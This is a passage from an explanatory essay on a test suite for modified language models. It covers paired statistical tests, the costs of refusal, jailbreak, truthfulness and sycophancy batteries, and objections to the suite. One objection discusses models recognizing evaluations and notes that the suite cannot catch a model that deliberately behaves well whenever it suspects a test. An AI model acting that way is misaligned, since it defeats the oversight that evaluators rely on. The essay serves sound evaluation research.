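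The rise in falsehoods is also significant, with a p-value of about 0.002, so it is almost certainly real, but the data don't show whether it is larger than 5 points. For plain harmful requests, the team can't say with confidence that there was any change. Both results are inconclusive, but only the first is good evidence of a change, so the team should publish the intervals too.

The checkpoint fails, even though the edit did what the team wanted and the capability scores held. The team would have missed this failure if it had looked only at an average of the 11 yes-or-no behaviors with a clearly better direction. That average falls by only about half a point, because the drop in needless refusals offsets most of the losses.

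The team might now try a weaker edit, and would need new jailbreak prompts to test it fairly. When it publishes a checkpoint, it can follow the standard Singh proposes for compressed models: state the margin, run a paired test at that margin, report the flips as well as the net change, compare the number of prompts with the number required, and release the result for every item. If the team also keeps the full replies, others can rescore them with a better judge.

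### What it would cost and what to drop first

The suite produces about 11,000 replies per version, or 32,000 for all three. Most replies are short for an 8-billion-parameter model that doesn't reason. At an average of 300 tokens per reply and 1,500 tokens per second on one rented GPU, generating all 32,000 takes just under two hours, plus time to process the long tool sessions. The AI judges would grade about 16,000 replies. At 1,000 tokens per reply and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, grading costs about $16.

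Human labeling takes much longer. Checking the judges on 100 pairs of replies in each of the four batteries (refusal, attack, truthfulness and lying) means reading 800 replies, or about 13 hours at a minute each. A reasoning model takes more computing time, because it needs two runs and may write thousands of tokens before each answer.

Someone who tests many versions of one model could cut computing by two-thirds by storing the replies of the original and the null build. Alteron reuses its stored results in this way. But Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when the same unmodified model ran on different servers, so stored replies are reliable only while the software and hardware stay the same.

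A publisher who can't afford the full suite should cut the oversight battery first if the model won't use tools. MASK should be cut next, because each item needs several replies and its labels are among the least certain. A publisher who already has item-by-item benchmark results can also skip the capability set. The set-up check, the refusal pairs and the attacks should stay, since the best-documented failures involve refusals and faulty set-ups. For a compressed copy, the publisher can use the refusal-wording score to choose which replies to grade first. Halving every battery is a poor way to save money, because most would then be too small to confirm that anything had stayed the same.

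### Objections to the suite

Publishers could tune their models to a public suite. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of MASK's 1,500 examples private to detect this. A group that tests other people's models could publish its method and a sample of its prompts, keep about a third private, and replace some of them each year. The private prompts should differ from the public ones in wording and format as well as subject. A publisher testing its own model can see all the prompts, so its results are weaker evidence than an outsider's.

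Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. But among the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had almost no correlation with the size of the shift. The model mentioned testing most often, on 75% of questions, in a condition where its behavior didn't change. Comparing two versions of one model reduces the problem if both recognize the test equally often, but a modification could change how often the model does so. Using real conversations also helps. Outside judges found Biyani and colleagues' tests much harder to recognize when they came from developers' recorded work than from benchmark tasks. Neither approach would catch a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

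Testing a steered model only at its strongest setting is not enough, because side effects don't always grow in proportion to the intended effect. At half of Buchan's main strength, Llama's agreement with true statements had already fallen from 96% to 78%. Doubling the strength lowered it only to 72%, while sycophantic agreement fell from 33% to 9%. At twice the main strength, about a third of the replies were unusable. A developer could run the full suite at the default and strongest settings, and only the refusal, attack and sycophancy batteries in between. Positive and negative settings need separate tests, because Raj found that hallucination rose in both directions.

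Some users want a model's disposition changed. A historian may prefer a Qwen model that no longer repeats official falsehoods about Tiananmen Square, and the Swiss court needed one that would translate descriptions of violent crimes. The suite allows for this by having the developer declare the intended changes first. But declaring one change shouldn't excuse others. A novelist who downloads an ablated model may not care how many jailbreaks it fulfills, but would probably want to know that it also invents more facts.
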